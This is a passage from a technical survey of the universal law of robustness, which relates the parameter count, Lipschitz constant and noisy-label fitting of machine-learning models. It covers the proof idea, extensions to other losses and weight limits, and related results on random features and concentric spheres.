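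- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, so that a function with a small Lipschitz constant stays close to its mean on almost all of them. The distribution may also be a mixture of a limited number of parts that each satisfy isoperimetry.
- The parameters are no larger than some fixed power of n and d, and a small change in them causes only a small change in the model's outputs.
- The model fits the training data below the noise level, with a mean squared error of at most σ² − ε.

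In this section ε is the margin by which the model beats the noise level, not the size of a perturbation. Under these assumptions, with high probability, every model in the class that fits this closely has

L ≥ (ε/σ)√(nd/p), up to constant and logarithmic factors.

The conference version of the paper has ε in place of ε/σ. Dividing by σ makes the bound stronger, because σ is at most 1 for labels in this range.

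As an example of a noise level, suppose every image in a group should be labelled +1, but annotators enter −1 by mistake 2% of the time. The average label is 0.96, and the variance is 1 − 0.96² = 0.078. A model that always outputs 0.96 has an expected error of 0.078, and no model can do better on new images from the group. If a model's training error is well below 0.078, it has memorised which images the annotators mislabelled.

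A model that fits every label exactly has zero training error, so ε = σ² and the factor ε/σ equals σ. Purely random labels of ±1 have σ = 1, so the bound becomes L ≥ √(nd/p). A two-layer network has about wd parameters, and substituting p = wd gives √(n/w), the bound that Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured. The theorem adds a logarithmic factor and the restriction on the size of the weights.

With n = 100,000 random labels and d = 100, nd is 10⁷. The table shows the bound on L for three model sizes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Since |f(x)| = 1 at every training point, L can guarantee a safe radius of at most 1/L around each point.

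| Parameters p | Neurons in a two-layer network | Lower bound on L | Largest guaranteed radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10⁶ | 10,000 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 10⁷ | 100,000 | 1 | 1 |

About n = 10⁵ parameters are enough to fit the labels, but a smooth fit takes d times as many, or about nd = 10⁷. The bound on L is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parameters, so reducing it by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many parameters.

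The law puts a lower limit on a function's steepest slope, but not on its average slope. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit the data with an exponentially small average squared slope. Such a function could be flat almost everywhere, with a narrow spike at each training point. A new input drawn from the same distribution would almost never land on a spike.

The theorem also concerns squared error only, though *Does Order Matter* (2026) mentions an extension to common classification losses.

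### Why one smooth function cannot fit random labels

The proof depends on isoperimetry. A distribution in d dimensions satisfies it with constant c if every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L obeys

P( |f(x) − mean of f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp( −dt² / (2cL²) )

For example, the function f(x) = x₁ on the unit sphere has L = 1 and can take any value from −1 to 1. But the squares of the d coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√d, or 0.03 when d = 1,000. With d = 1,000 and c = 1, the chance that any function with L = 1 is 0.2 or more away from its mean is at most 2e⁻²⁰, about four in a billion. For L = 10, the bound is 1.6, which is no restriction because a probability can't exceed 1. So a function that varies much over high-dimensional data has to be steep somewhere.

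High-dimensional Gaussians and uniform distributions on spheres and hypercubes satisfy isoperimetry when scaled to a fixed overall size. So do some distributions on curved surfaces of lower dimension. Bubeck and Sellke consider the isoperimetry assumption realistic because many researchers believe that natural images lie near such a surface. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves a weaker bound of √(n/p) for arbitrary distributions.

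The argument is easiest to follow for purely random labels and an exact fit. Take one function f, chosen before anyone draws the data. About half the points will have the label +1 and half −1. The mean of f must be at least 1 away from one of these values, say +1. At every point labelled +1, f then has to differ from its mean by at least 1. By isoperimetry, the chance of this at one point is at most about exp(−d/L²), leaving out constants. About n/2 independent points have to satisfy the condition, so the probabilities multiply, and the chance that f fits all the data is at most about

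exp(−nd/L²)

For n = 100,000, d = 100 and L = 3, this is e raised to the power of minus 1.1 million.

### Why having many functions to choose from is not enough

Nobody trains a network by choosing one function in advance. Training looks at the data and picks a function from a huge class, so the proof has to show that even the best choice in the class will fail. If the class contains N functions, the chance that at least one of them fits is at most N times the chance for a single function (mathematicians call this a union bound). The result is

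N × exp(−nd/L²) = exp(log N − nd/L²)

If log N is much smaller than nd/L², it is very unlikely that any function in the class with Lipschitz constant L or less fits the data.

A class with p real-valued parameters contains infinitely many functions. But nearly equal parameters give nearly equal functions, so a finite grid of parameter settings, called a net, can approximate the whole class. If each parameter can take a million values, the net has N = 10⁶ᵖ points, and log N is 13.8p. A thousand times as many values per parameter would raise log N only to 20.7p, because the factor multiplying p is the logarithm of the number of values. If we ignore this factor, the net contains about exp(p) functions.

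A fit therefore requires p to be at least about nd/L², or equivalently L ≥ √(nd/p). In the example, with p = 10⁵ and L = 3, the exponent is 100,000 minus 1.1 million, so a fit is practically impossible. With p = 10⁷, the exponent is positive and the argument no longer rules out a fit.

Earlier attempts to prove the two-layer conjecture aimed to measure the size of the whole set of two-layer networks directly. Starting from a single function instead makes the proof much shorter and removes nearly everything specific to neural networks. Amin Karbasi of Yale University described the proof to Quanta Magazine as "very elementary — no heavy math".

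### Labels that are only partly random

Real labels are mostly predictable, and models need not fit them exactly. To handle this, Bubeck and Sellke split each label y into its expected value g(x) and the noise z = y − g(x). The training error then has three terms:

mean of (y − f)² = mean of z² + 2 × mean of z(g − f) + mean of (g − f)²

With enough data, the mean of z² is close to σ², and the mean of z × g is close to zero because the noise averages to zero at every input. The final term can't be negative. So the training error can fall to σ² − ε only if the model's outputs correlate with the noise, with the mean of z × f at least about ε/2. Bubeck and Sellke lower this bound to ε/4 to allow for random fluctuations in the other terms.

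The remaining step is to show that one fixed smooth function is very unlikely to have such a correlation. Let m be the mean of f. Then z × f = z × m + z × (f − m). The average of z × m is close to zero for every function in the class, since the noise averages out and m is between −1 and 1.

Isoperimetry limits the other part. The difference f − m has a typical size of L/√d, and the noise has a typical size of σ. Averaging n independent products of the two gives a correlation of about σL/√(nd). A correlation of order ε is larger than this by a factor of ε√(nd)/(σL), and its probability falls exponentially with the square of that factor. Applying the union bound to exp(p) functions gives a total probability of about

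exp( p − ε²nd/(σ²L²) )

which is negligible unless L is at least about (ε/σ)√(nd/p). This is the universal law.

The same calculation also bounds overfitting. The training error of a model with p parameters and Lipschitz constant L can fall below the noise level by at most about σL√(p/(nd)), so smoother models can memorise less noise. Bubeck and Sellke therefore also present their result as an improved bound on the gap between training and test error.

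The argument still works if the inputs form several clusters, such as one for each digit in MNIST. A function f can be near +1 on one cluster and near −1 on another without being steep, because the clusters are far apart. This helps f predict the correct labels, but not the label noise within each cluster. The proof compares f with its mean on each cluster, and requires enough data points per cluster for the noise to average out.

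The proof gives explicit constants, but they make the bound weak. For a finite class and exactly fitted random labels, the conference version gives a bound on L that is 81 times smaller than √(nd/log N), even with c = 1. In the example with 10⁵ parameters, this would reduce the bound from 10 to about 0.12, before any logarithmic factor. Two nearby points with opposite labels already force L to be at least 1.41, so a bound of 0.12 is useless. The law therefore shows how L must change as n, d and p grow, but it can't give a useful minimum size for a particular network of moderate size.

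### How close functions can come to the bound

Bubeck and Sellke construct functions that come close to their lower bound, which shows that the bound could not be raised much.

Random points on a high-dimensional unit sphere are all at least 1 apart with high probability. We can build a function by placing a bump at each training point, with a height equal to the point's label, that falls to zero at a distance of 1/2. The bumps don't overlap, so the function fits every label and its slope is never more than 2. Describing it takes d coordinates and one label for each point, or n(d + 1) numbers. In the example, that is about 10⁷ parameters for an L of order 1, which agrees with the last row of the table.

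Smaller models can use the same idea if they first project the inputs onto a fixed subspace of p/n dimensions, so that describing the bumps takes only about p numbers. The projection multiplies typical distances by √(p/(nd)). The bumps have to narrow by the same factor, which makes them √(nd/p) times as steep, as in the law. With p = 10⁶ in the example, the subspace has 10 dimensions, distances shrink to 0.32 times their original size, and the slope grows by a factor of 3.2.

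With p = 10⁵, the projection would put all 100,000 points on a line, where many of them would be very close together. The construction therefore works only if p exceeds n by a logarithmic factor.

These functions would be very poor classifiers. In high dimensions, a new input is usually about 1.41 away from every training point, which puts it outside all the bumps, so the first construction outputs zero. A small Lipschitz constant and a perfect fit to the training data therefore don't guarantee good robust accuracy on new inputs.

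The constructions are also not two-layer networks of the corresponding size. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) gives a two-layer ReLU network with 2n neurons that fits n well-separated points on the sphere with L below 5. Each pair of neurons produces a bump around one data point. This matches the conjecture, up to a logarithmic factor, when there are about as many neurons as data points. It is still unknown whether two-layer networks with far fewer neurons can reach √(n/w).

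### Sparse weights and depth

Large networks often have many weights equal to zero, and Bubeck and Sellke prove a version of the law for this case. If at most s of the p parameters are non-zero, s replaces p in the bound, up to logarithms. The net then has to cover every choice of which s parameters are non-zero. There are at most pˢ such choices, so they add at most s × log p to log N. For a model with 10⁸ parameters, 99% of them zero, 10⁶ replaces 10⁸ in the bound, so in the example above L must still be at least about 3.2.

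The sparse version would not count the many zero weights in the first layer of Mądry's robust MNIST network. Reusing a weight doesn't add to the count either, so each weight in a convolutional filter is one parameter in the grid.

Deeper networks can need a finer grid, because a small change to a weight in an early layer passes through all the later layers, and each may amplify it. If every layer can double the change, 20 layers can amplify it about a million times, so the grid must be about a million times finer. The logarithm of this factor grows in proportion to the number of layers D, so log N can be as large as pD, up to logarithmic factors, and the lower bound falls to (ε/σ)√(nd/(pD)). For 100 layers, this is ten times lower than the bound without D. The factor D disappears if the layers' combined amplification stays below a fixed power of n and d.

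VC dimension also grows with depth at a fixed parameter count. But a lower bound that weakens with depth doesn't show that deeper networks are more robust, so it doesn't explain the advantage Gowal and colleagues found for depth.

### Unbounded weights and the original conjecture

The law requires bounded parameters because a single real number can hold unlimited information. For instance, its digits could list all n labels. Without a bound, the number of parameters no longer limits what a model can memorise, and no finite grid covers all the possible parameter settings. Bubeck and Sellke construct three-layer networks with unbounded weights that violate the law.

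The original conjecture allowed two-layer networks with weights of any size, so the universal law did not settle it. In a July 2026 preprint, Shmalo claims to prove the conjecture for ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations, with a bound that is weaker than conjectured by one logarithmic factor.

His argument uses the kinks in a ReLU network's output. Each neuron switches on at a hyperplane, a flat boundary in the input space where the slope of f changes abruptly. The slope in any direction is between −L and L, so no kink can change it by more than 2L. Two neurons with enormous opposite weights could cancel each other's kinks, but only if both kinks lie on the same hyperplane, and then a single neuron can replace the pair. After all such replacements, no neuron can change the slope by more than 2L, however large the original weights were. A finite grid can then cover the possible functions,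 and the rest of the proof resembles Bubeck and Sellke's.

Shmalo also proves a version that counts distinct kink hyperplanes instead of neurons. Under this version, adding neurons that duplicate existing kinks doesn't lower the bound on L.

The method doesn't extend to smooth activation functions in general. For a smooth ψ, the combination (ψ(t + η) − ψ(t))/η uses two neurons with output weights of size 1/η. As η shrinks, these weights grow without limit, but the resulting function can stay smooth, with no kink from which to infer their size. The conjecture therefore remains open for many smooth activations. The version without a logarithm is also open for most network widths, even for ReLU.

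### The comparison with MNIST

Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with Mądry's MNIST experiment, and called the comparison "highly speculative". MNIST has n = 60,000 training images with d = 784 pixels each, so nd is about 4.7 × 10⁷. But many pixels are always dark and neighbouring pixels are related, so the images vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which reduces nd to between about 10⁶ and 10⁷.

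This overlaps the range in which Mądry's networks became robust, about 2 × 10⁵ to 3 × 10⁶ parameters. The classical rule of one parameter per training example would give only about 6 × 10⁴.

The comparison requires several more assumptions, which Bubeck and Sellke point out:

- The theorem needs noisy labels, but MNIST's labels are almost all correct. They suggest treating the difficult images as noise, with a noise level equal to the few per cent of test images that good ordinary models get wrong.
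- The law concerns training error and L, while Mądry measured robust accuracy on test images. They assume that high robust accuracy implies both a low training error and a small L.
- The law uses the ℓ2 norm, while Mądry's attacks used ℓ∞. They expect a similar law to hold for ℓ∞.

Even with these assumptions, the agreement is only weak evidence for the law. Nobody measured the effective dimension for this comparison, and the prediction varies by a factor of ten across the assumed range. The calculation also sets the constant in the law to 1, although the proof gives a far smaller one. If the prediction of at least 10⁶ parameters were exact, Mądry's networks with 2 × 10⁵ parameters should not have reached 90%. The comparison does support the weaker claim that robustness on MNIST took more parameters than there are training images.

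### The estimate for ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a good robust model for ImageNet needs at least 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. They counted 1.4 × 10⁷ images with about 2 × 10⁵ input values each, and guessed that the effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude smaller than the number of input values, or about 2,000. Multiplying this dimension by the number of images gives 2.8 × 10¹⁰. Robustly trained ImageNet networks had between 10⁸ and 10⁹ parameters at the time, so Bubeck and Sellke raised the possibility that robust ImageNet models did not exist yet because the networks were too small.

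The figure of 1.4 × 10⁷ is the size of the full ImageNet collection. The usual benchmark for robust classifiers is its 1,000-class subset, which has about 1.3 million training images. With that number and the same effective dimension, nd is about 2.6 × 10⁹, so the estimate falls to between 10⁹ and 10¹⁰.

Most current robust ImageNet models are below both ranges. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, which each have about 200 million parameters. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* reports scaling the largest adversarially trained models from 200 million to 1 billion parameters. A billion parameters is 10 to 100 times fewer than Bubeck and Sellke's estimate, but close to the lower end of the corrected one. However, the same project enlarged the training set, which raises nd.

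For CIFAR-10, the prediction depends heavily on what counts as training data. The dataset has 50,000 training images with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 input values each, so nd is 1.5 × 10⁸ even using the full input dimension. The leading network is larger than that, with about 365 million parameters. But Bartoldson and colleagues trained some of their networks on 100 million generated images. If those images count, an effective dimension of only 15 gives nd = 1.5 × 10⁹, more than four times the parameter count of their largest network in those experiments.

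In the experiments, more images made the networks more robust. Where the law applies, adding images without adding parameters raises the lower bound on L. The results are consistent with the law because it applies only to models that fit their training data below the noise level. These networks saw nearly every image only once, so they probably had little opportunity to memorise noise in the labels.

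## What remains of the law when its assumptions change?

The universal law assumes isoperimetric inputs, weights of limited size, squared error and noisy labels. Later theorems weaken most of these assumptions but usually give weaker bounds. Some of these bounds give almost no information about smoothness, because they never exceed a small constant for models that can fit the data.

### Inputs without isoperimetry

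The factor d in √(nd/p) comes from isoperimetry, which keeps a function with Lipschitz constant L within about L/√d of its mean at most inputs. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang assume only that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1. A function can then differ from its mean by about L at a typical input, and the same style of proof gives

L ≥ ε√(n/p), up to constant and logarithmic factors

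where ε is again the margin by which the model beats the noise level. This bound holds for every ℓp norm, including ℓ∞, not just for ℓ2.

Bubeck and Sellke mention an intermediate case, in which the inputs satisfy a Poincaré inequality. Under this inequality, a function's average squared slope is at least a fixed multiple of its variance. This is weaker than the condition behind most examples of isoperimetry. The table compares the three bounds for n = 100,000 random labels and d = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

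| Assumption about the inputs | Lower bound on L | Parameters needed for L of order 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Isoperimetry | √(nd/p) | 10⁷ |
| Poincaré inequality | n√d/p | 10⁶ |
| Inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 | √(n/p) | 10⁵ |

Wu, Huang and Zhang conclude from their bound that p of order n may be enough for a smooth fit. They add that networks with about 10⁶ parameters can robustly fit CIFAR-10's 50,000 images.

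For some distributions, order n parameters are enough. Suppose every input has one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, and that d = n = 1,000. The 1,000 possible inputs are all √2 apart, so a model can place a bump of radius 1/2 at each one and keep its slope at or below 2. The positions are known in advance, so the model needs only 1,000 adjustable heights, compared with nd = 10⁶ parameters under isoperimetry. Some inputs will occur more than once with conflicting labels, but the model can still remove about 63% of the noise in purely random labels.

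A weaker lower bound doesn't show that fewer parameters are enough in general. Isoperimetric inputs still require about nd parameters, and nobody knows how close photographs are to either case.

The bound √(n/p) also adds little to the classical rule that fitting n noisy labels takes about n parameters. A fixed function with values between −1 and 1 is very unlikely to follow the noise at n points closely, however steep it is. By the union bound, a class with far fewer than ε²n parameters almost certainly contains no function that fits below the noise level (again ignoring logarithms). Once p is large enough for a fit, ε√(n/p) is at most of order 1.

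The paper presents the bound √(n/p) as a proof of the two-layer conjecture for networks with weights of limited size. But the conjectured bound is √(n/w), where w is the number of neurons. A two-layer network has about wd parameters, so √(n/p) is smaller than the conjectured bound by a factor of √d.

### When more data makes a smooth fit harder

Wu, Huang and Zhang also prove a bound that doesn't depend on the model's size. If the inputs lie in the same ball, any function that fits n noisy labels below the noise level has L of at least order εn^(1/d). This is because n points in a d-dimensional ball can't all be much more than n^(−1/d) apart, so a function that memorises noisy labels has to change quickly between neighbours.

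This bound rises with n, an effect they call the curse of big data. It falls as d rises, because points can lie farther apart in a space with more dimensions. They suggest that people with very large datasets might discard some data or add input coordinates that spread the points out.

For a million examples, n^(1/d) is 1,000 in two dimensions, 4 in ten dimensions and 1.15 in a hundred. The bound rules out a constant L only when n grows faster than exponentially in d. The constants in the proof weaken the bound much further, so in ten dimensions, even for purely random labels, it exceeds 1 only with more than 10²⁹ examples.

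The advice to discard data also makes sense only for a model that will memorise the noise, unlike the CIFAR-10 networks, which saw most generated images only once.

The same paper has a result in the opposite direction. For any learning method that outputs functions with L of at most 1, there is some distribution in ten dimensions on which the method's expected squared error on new data is at least 0.25 above the noise level if it has fewer than 4¹⁰/2, or about 524,000, examples. This is a worst case over distributions, so it doesn't give a useful sample size for ordinary data.

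### Weights without a size limit

The limit on the weights enters the law through the grid that approximates the model class. Bubeck and Sellke bound the logarithm of the number of grid points by

p × log(1 + 60WJ/ε)

where W is the diameter of the set of allowed parameter settings and J is the most that the output can change per unit change in the parameters. If W and J are at most fixed powers of n and d, the logarithm is small. If W can be exponentially large in n, the logarithm is about n, which cancels the n in the lower bound on L.

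Their three-layer counterexample uses this. The signs of an input's d coordinates divide the unit sphere into 2^d cells. With at most 2^d/100 random data points, most points are alone in their cells. There are 2^(2^d) ways to label all the cells with +1 and −1. For each labelling, Bubeck and Sellke take a function that equals the label in each cell, except in thin strips along the boundaries, where it changes from one value to another. The strips are about 1/d^(3/2) wide, so each function has a Lipschitz constant of order d^(3/2).

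A single adjustable parameter then picks one function from the numbered list. With high probability, some value of it fits at least three quarters of the labels exactly. For d = 30, this works for about 10 million points. Without the logarithm, the law for p = 1 would require L to be about √(nd), or 18,000, while d^(3/2) is only 164. But the parameter can be more than 300 million digits long. Its logarithm is at least 69n, so the theorem still holds when the logarithm is included.

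Bubeck and Sellke turn the list into a network using the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, which expresses any continuous function of several variables through sums and functions of one variable. A single activation function stores all the one-variable functions. They don't know how to describe it explicitly, and they leave open whether ReLU networks allow a similar construction.

The logarithm also limits the benefit of distillation, which means training a large network and then transferring what it has learned to a small one. Bubeck and Sellke argue that this improves the small network's trade-off by at most a logarithmic factor in the size of the large network, so the large network would have to be exponentially large to make much difference.

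Husain and Balle (2021), in *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks*, limit the size of the weights much more strictly and don't count parameters at all. They use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random signs:

R = average over random signs s of ( max over f of (1/n) × Σ sᵢ f(xᵢ) )

R is 1 for a class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the data, and 0 for a single fixed function. For randomly labeled points on the unit sphere, every function in the class with a mean squared error below about 0.26 provably has L of at least about 0.007/R.

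For a two-layer network, let A be the length of the output weight vector and B the length of the longest input weight vector of any neuron. Then R is at most about AB√(w/n), which gives L ≥ c√(n/w)/(AB). Husain and Balle regard this as the original conjecture for networks with bounded weights.

But weights this small also limit the network's ability to fit the labels. If a model's mean squared error on ±1 labels is at most 0.26, the average product of its outputs and the labels is at least 0.37. A class that can usually achieve this for random labels has R of at least about 0.37, so the theorem gives a lower bound on L of at most about 0.02, while the distance between points with opposite labels already forces L to be of order 1. The theorem does show that, with A and B fixed, even a steep fit to random labels takes a number of neurons proportional to n.

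Husain and Balle's version for D layers limits the sum of the absolute weights entering each neuron to B, and gives L ≥ c√n/(2B)^D. Neither the width nor p appears in this bound. With B = 1 and n = 100,000, the bound falls to order 1 at about nine layers. The ℓ∞ version adds a factor of √log(2d) to the denominator. The weakness of both versions is that a network with few layers and small weights can't fit the labels.

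### Classification losses

Researchers usually train classifiers with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. Bubeck and Sellke outline an extension to other losses for models with a single output. Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence*, extend the law to models with several outputs and to a family of losses that includes squared error and cross-entropy. Each loss in the family comes from a convex function φ:

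loss(y, ŷ) = φ(y) − φ(ŷ) − ∇φ(ŷ) · (y − ŷ)

This is the gap, at the label y, between φ and its tangent line at the prediction ŷ. For φ(y) = y², the gap equals (y − ŷ)².

For all these losses, the best possible prediction for an input is its average label. Das and colleagues point out that essentially no other losses have this property. The noise level is the expected loss of the best prediction, so it doesn't depend on the model.

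In the earlier example, annotators mislabel a group of images 2% of the time. The best prediction gives the correct class a probability of 0.98, so the noise level for cross-entropy is −0.98 ln 0.98 − 0.02 ln 0.02 = 0.098.

For a model with K outputs, the bound is

L ≥ (ε/K)√(nd/p), up to constant and logarithmic factors

where L now describes how fast the predicted probabilities change. The K makes the bound weak when there are many classes. With ten classes, the number of parameters needed for a given L falls by a factor of 100, and with ImageNet's 1,000 classes it falls by a factor of a million. Das and colleagues obtain a stronger bound for cross-entropy specifically.

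A lower bound on L is meaningful only if the loss penalises small margins. No such law can hold for the error rate alone, because scaling down all of a network's scores lowers L without changing any answer.

### Labels without noise, and training that stops early

Without noise, the labels might follow a simple smooth rule that a small model can represent. Suppose each point on the unit sphere is labeled with its first coordinate. The linear function f(x) = x₁ then fits any number of points exactly with L = 1 and only d parameters, so the law's requirement of about nd parameters would not hold.

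Bubeck and Sellke think that versions of the law might hold for noiseless labels, but that these versions would have to account for how training algorithms find a solution, not just what a model can represent. In practice, large datasets contain some noise. Wu, Huang and Zhang cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the examples in the most-cited datasets are mislabeled.

A model trained on noisy labels can also avoid the law's conclusion by not fitting the noise. If training stops once the error reaches the noise level, ε is zero and so is the lower bound on L. In the example with 2% wrong labels, the noise level for squared error is 0.078. With n = 100,000 and d = 100, the law requires about 780,000 parameters for L = 1 if the model fits every label exactly. If training stops at an error of 0.07, the requirement falls to about 8,000. (Both figures leave out constants and logarithms.)

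Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments by Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter as confirmation that early stopping works. Those experiments concern robust overfitting, in which continued adversarial training improves robustness on the training images but worsens it on test images. Early stopping removes the law's reason for needing a large network, but it doesn't guarantee that a small network will be robust.

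### From the Lipschitz constant to robust test accuracy

The law concerns the steepest slope of a function that fits its training set, but an attack on a deployed classifier starts from a new input. Bubeck and Sellke call the relationship between training error, worst-case smoothness and robust test error a "fantastic open problem". They also mention that two-layer networks face no trade-off between size and smoothness when smoothness is measured by the Barron norm, since a network can be as small as possible and still have the lowest possible Barron norm.

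*Does Order Matter* (2026) connects L to robust test error for squared loss. Let ρ be the largest perturbation that the attacker can make. The output can change by at most Lρ within this radius, so the robust training error, measured under the worst allowed perturbation, is at most

(√(training error) + Lρ)²

The robust test error is at least σ², because no model can predict the noise in new labels. If a model fits random labels exactly, with L = 2 and ρ = 0.1, its robust training error is at most 0.04, but its robust test error is at least 1. A smooth model that memorises noise therefore looks robust on its training set even though it has learned nothing useful for new inputs. Its ordinary test error is also at least 1, so the gap comes from the noise, not the attack.

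The paper then uses Rademacher complexity to turn the gap into a lower bound on L. For the whole class of functions with a given Lipschitz constant, it reports the same order, n^(1/d), as Wu, Huang and Zhang. It also considers only functions whose robust loss is small, with a mean square of at most r. The lower bound then depends on ρ and on the term √(r/n). If ρ stays fixed while n grows, this bound levels off at

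L ≥ (σ − √(σ² − ε)) / ρ

which is 1/ρ for an exact fit to purely random labels.

The number of parameters doesn't appear in either result, and according to the paper it would enter only with a further assumption, such as isoperimetry. The paper therefore proves a link between memorised noise, smoothness and the gap between training and test error. It doesn't show that larger networks have higher robust test accuracy, or that small ones must have low accuracy.

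### Enough parameters but no robustness

Even where the law applies, a model can have far more than nd parameters and still be fragile. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) proves this for random features models, two-layer networks with a random first layer. Training adjusts only the output weights, so p equals the width w.

One measure of robustness is a model's sensitivity at a new input z, which is the length of z times the length of the output's gradient at z. If the sensitivity is 10, a perturbation 1% as long as z can change the output by about 0.1. A robust model's sensitivity should stay bounded as the numbers of data points and dimensions grow.

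For ordinary training on noisy labels, Bombari and colleagues show that the sensitivity is at least of order n^(1/6) however large p is, whereas the law's bound, √(nd/p), shrinks towards zero as p grows. Increasing p does not help because its effects on two factors in the sensitivity cancel. The factor that measures how the gradient at z lines up with the training data grows in proportion to p, and the factor from fitting the labels shrinks in proportion to 1/p.

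The proof requires p to be much larger than both n and d, and n to be somewhat smaller than d^(3/2). It also requires the activation function's average slope on Gaussian inputs to be nonzero. This holds for tanh, an S-shaped activation function, but not for the square function, whose positive and negative slopes cancel. In simulations with d = 1,000 and up to 1,600 data points, the sensitivity levelled off as p grew with tanh but kept falling with the square function. The activation function had a similar effect when the data were pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

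Bombari and colleagues get the opposite result for the neural tangent kernel, a model that approximates a network by its linear response to small changes in the starting weights. This model has about as many parameters as the original two-layer network. For activation functions that are symmetric around zero, its sensitivity is at most of order √(nd/p), up to a logarithm, once there are at least about as many neurons as data points. The model is therefore robust at typical test inputs when p is somewhat larger than nd. The bound matches the law's rate, but sensitivity at a typical input is a weaker measure than L, which is set by the steepest point anywhere. The two results show that models with the same number of parameters can be robust or fragile, depending on which weights training can change and on the activation function.

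Unlike these two models, the random features models in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) are trained adversarially. The labels are a linear function of Gaussian inputs plus noise, and the attacker can move each input by up to ε in ℓ2 distance. The paper derives an exact formula for the squared error under attack when n, d and p are all large and in fixed proportions. Simulations with 100 dimensions and 300 data points closely match the formula.

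Without an attack, the error is lowest when p/n is infinitely large. With noiseless labels, three data points per dimension and ε up to 0.5, the error under attack is lowest at a finite p/n above 1, and adding more parameters raises it. With ε = 0.1 and at least 100 data points per dimension, the error in some cases rises with p/n over the whole range.

For ε of 1 or more, the adversarially trained model does worse at every size than a model that always outputs zero. This result is less relevant to adversarial perturbations in the usual sense, because moving the input by 1 in this set-up can change the correct answer by a full standard deviation. The results for ε = 0.1 are more convincing because the correct answer barely changes.

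These findings differ from those of the image experiments, in which larger adversarially trained networks were usually more robust. One likely reason is that training adjusted every layer of the image networks, while the first layer of a random features model stays fixed however many neurons it has.

The universal law applies only to models that fit their training data below the noise level, so the findings don't contradict it. Hassani and Javanmard argue that a robust model may do better if it doesn't fit the training data exactly. In their set-up, the true linear function has only d parameters and a Lipschitz constant of 1, and it doesn't fit the noise in the labels.

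## Does robustness need a larger network when labels carry no noise?

Robustness can require a larger network even without label noise. How much larger depends on whether the network must be robust only on its training points or also on new inputs. About nd non-zero weights are enough to fit n training points robustly. Robust accuracy on new inputs can require exponentially many parameters in d, although in the known examples the labels follow no simple pattern.

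The proofs in this section work by counting the flat pieces in a decision boundary or the labellings that a network must be able to produce. They don't involve noise or the Lipschitz constant. Here ε is again the size of the perturbation.

### Two concentric spheres

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) study a simple problem in which two classes lie on spheres of different radii, both centred at the origin. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function in each, so its decision boundary consists of flat pieces, at most one per region.

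In two dimensions the spheres are circles and the boundary is a closed chain of line segments. Suppose the radii are 1 and 3. Without an attacker, the chain only has to stay between the circles. The longest segment that fits touches the inner circle at its midpoint and ends on the outer circle. It spans an angle of 2 arccos(1/3), or about 141 degrees, as seen from the centre, so three segments are enough to surround the inner circle.

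An attacker who can move each point by ε in ℓ2 distance forces the boundary to stay between the radii 1 + ε and 3 − ε. The number of segments must then be at least

π / arccos( (1 + ε) / (3 − ε) )

| ε | Radii that the boundary must stay between | Fewest segments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 and 2.5 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 and 2.1 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 and 2.01 | 23 |
| 0.999 | 1.999 and 2.001 | 71 |

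At ε = 1 only the circle of radius 2 remains, and no finite chain of segments can follow it exactly.

In d dimensions, let R be the radius of the sphere midway between the two classes, and let τ be the distance that the boundary may stray from it. For radii 1 and 3, R = 2 and τ = 1 − ε. The boundary encloses a ball of radius R − τ, so its area is at least the surface area of that ball. Each flat piece has to fit between the radii R − τ and R + τ, so it fits inside a flat (d − 1)-dimensional ball of radius 2√(Rτ). Dividing the total area by the largest possible area of one piece gives a lower bound on the number of regions:

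2√π × Γ((d + 1)/2) / Γ(d/2) × ( (R − τ)² / (4Rτ) )^((d − 1)/2)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, and the ratio of the two gammas grows only as √(d/2). (The published theorem has R² in place of (R − τ)², apparently because of a slip in the last step of the proof, which makes the bound slightly too large.)

With ε = 0.9, the network needs at least 6,800 regions in 10 dimensions and 6 × 10³³ in 100 dimensions. But the bound grows exponentially with d only if τ is below about 0.17R, which for these spheres means ε above 0.66. Even ordinary accuracy takes many regions in high dimensions. It takes at least 680 in 100 dimensions, because a piece of the boundary that stays between the radii 1 and 3 can't extend more than 70.5 degrees from some central direction, and a cap of that size covers less than 1/680 of the sphere.

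Khoury and Hadfield-Menell conclude that robustness sometimes requires larger models. However, a network doesn't have to be huge to have a huge number of regions. Each ReLU neuron is either on or off at a given input, so w neurons can produce up to 2^w regions, and the number of regions alone shows only that the network needs at least 113 neurons.

A modest two-layer network is enough. The class depends only on x₁² + x₂² + … , and a ReLU network can approximate each square with connected line segments. If each segment spans an interval of length 0.175, it overestimates the square by at most 0.0077. Over 100 coordinates the error is at most 0.77, less than the gap of 2.1² − 1.9² = 0.8 between the perturbed classes. This takes 24 neurons per coordinate, or 2,400 in total. The same method separates the unperturbed spheres with 1,200 neurons, so in this construction robustness at 90% of the largest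 possible ε only doubles the width.

### Clues that an attacker can erase

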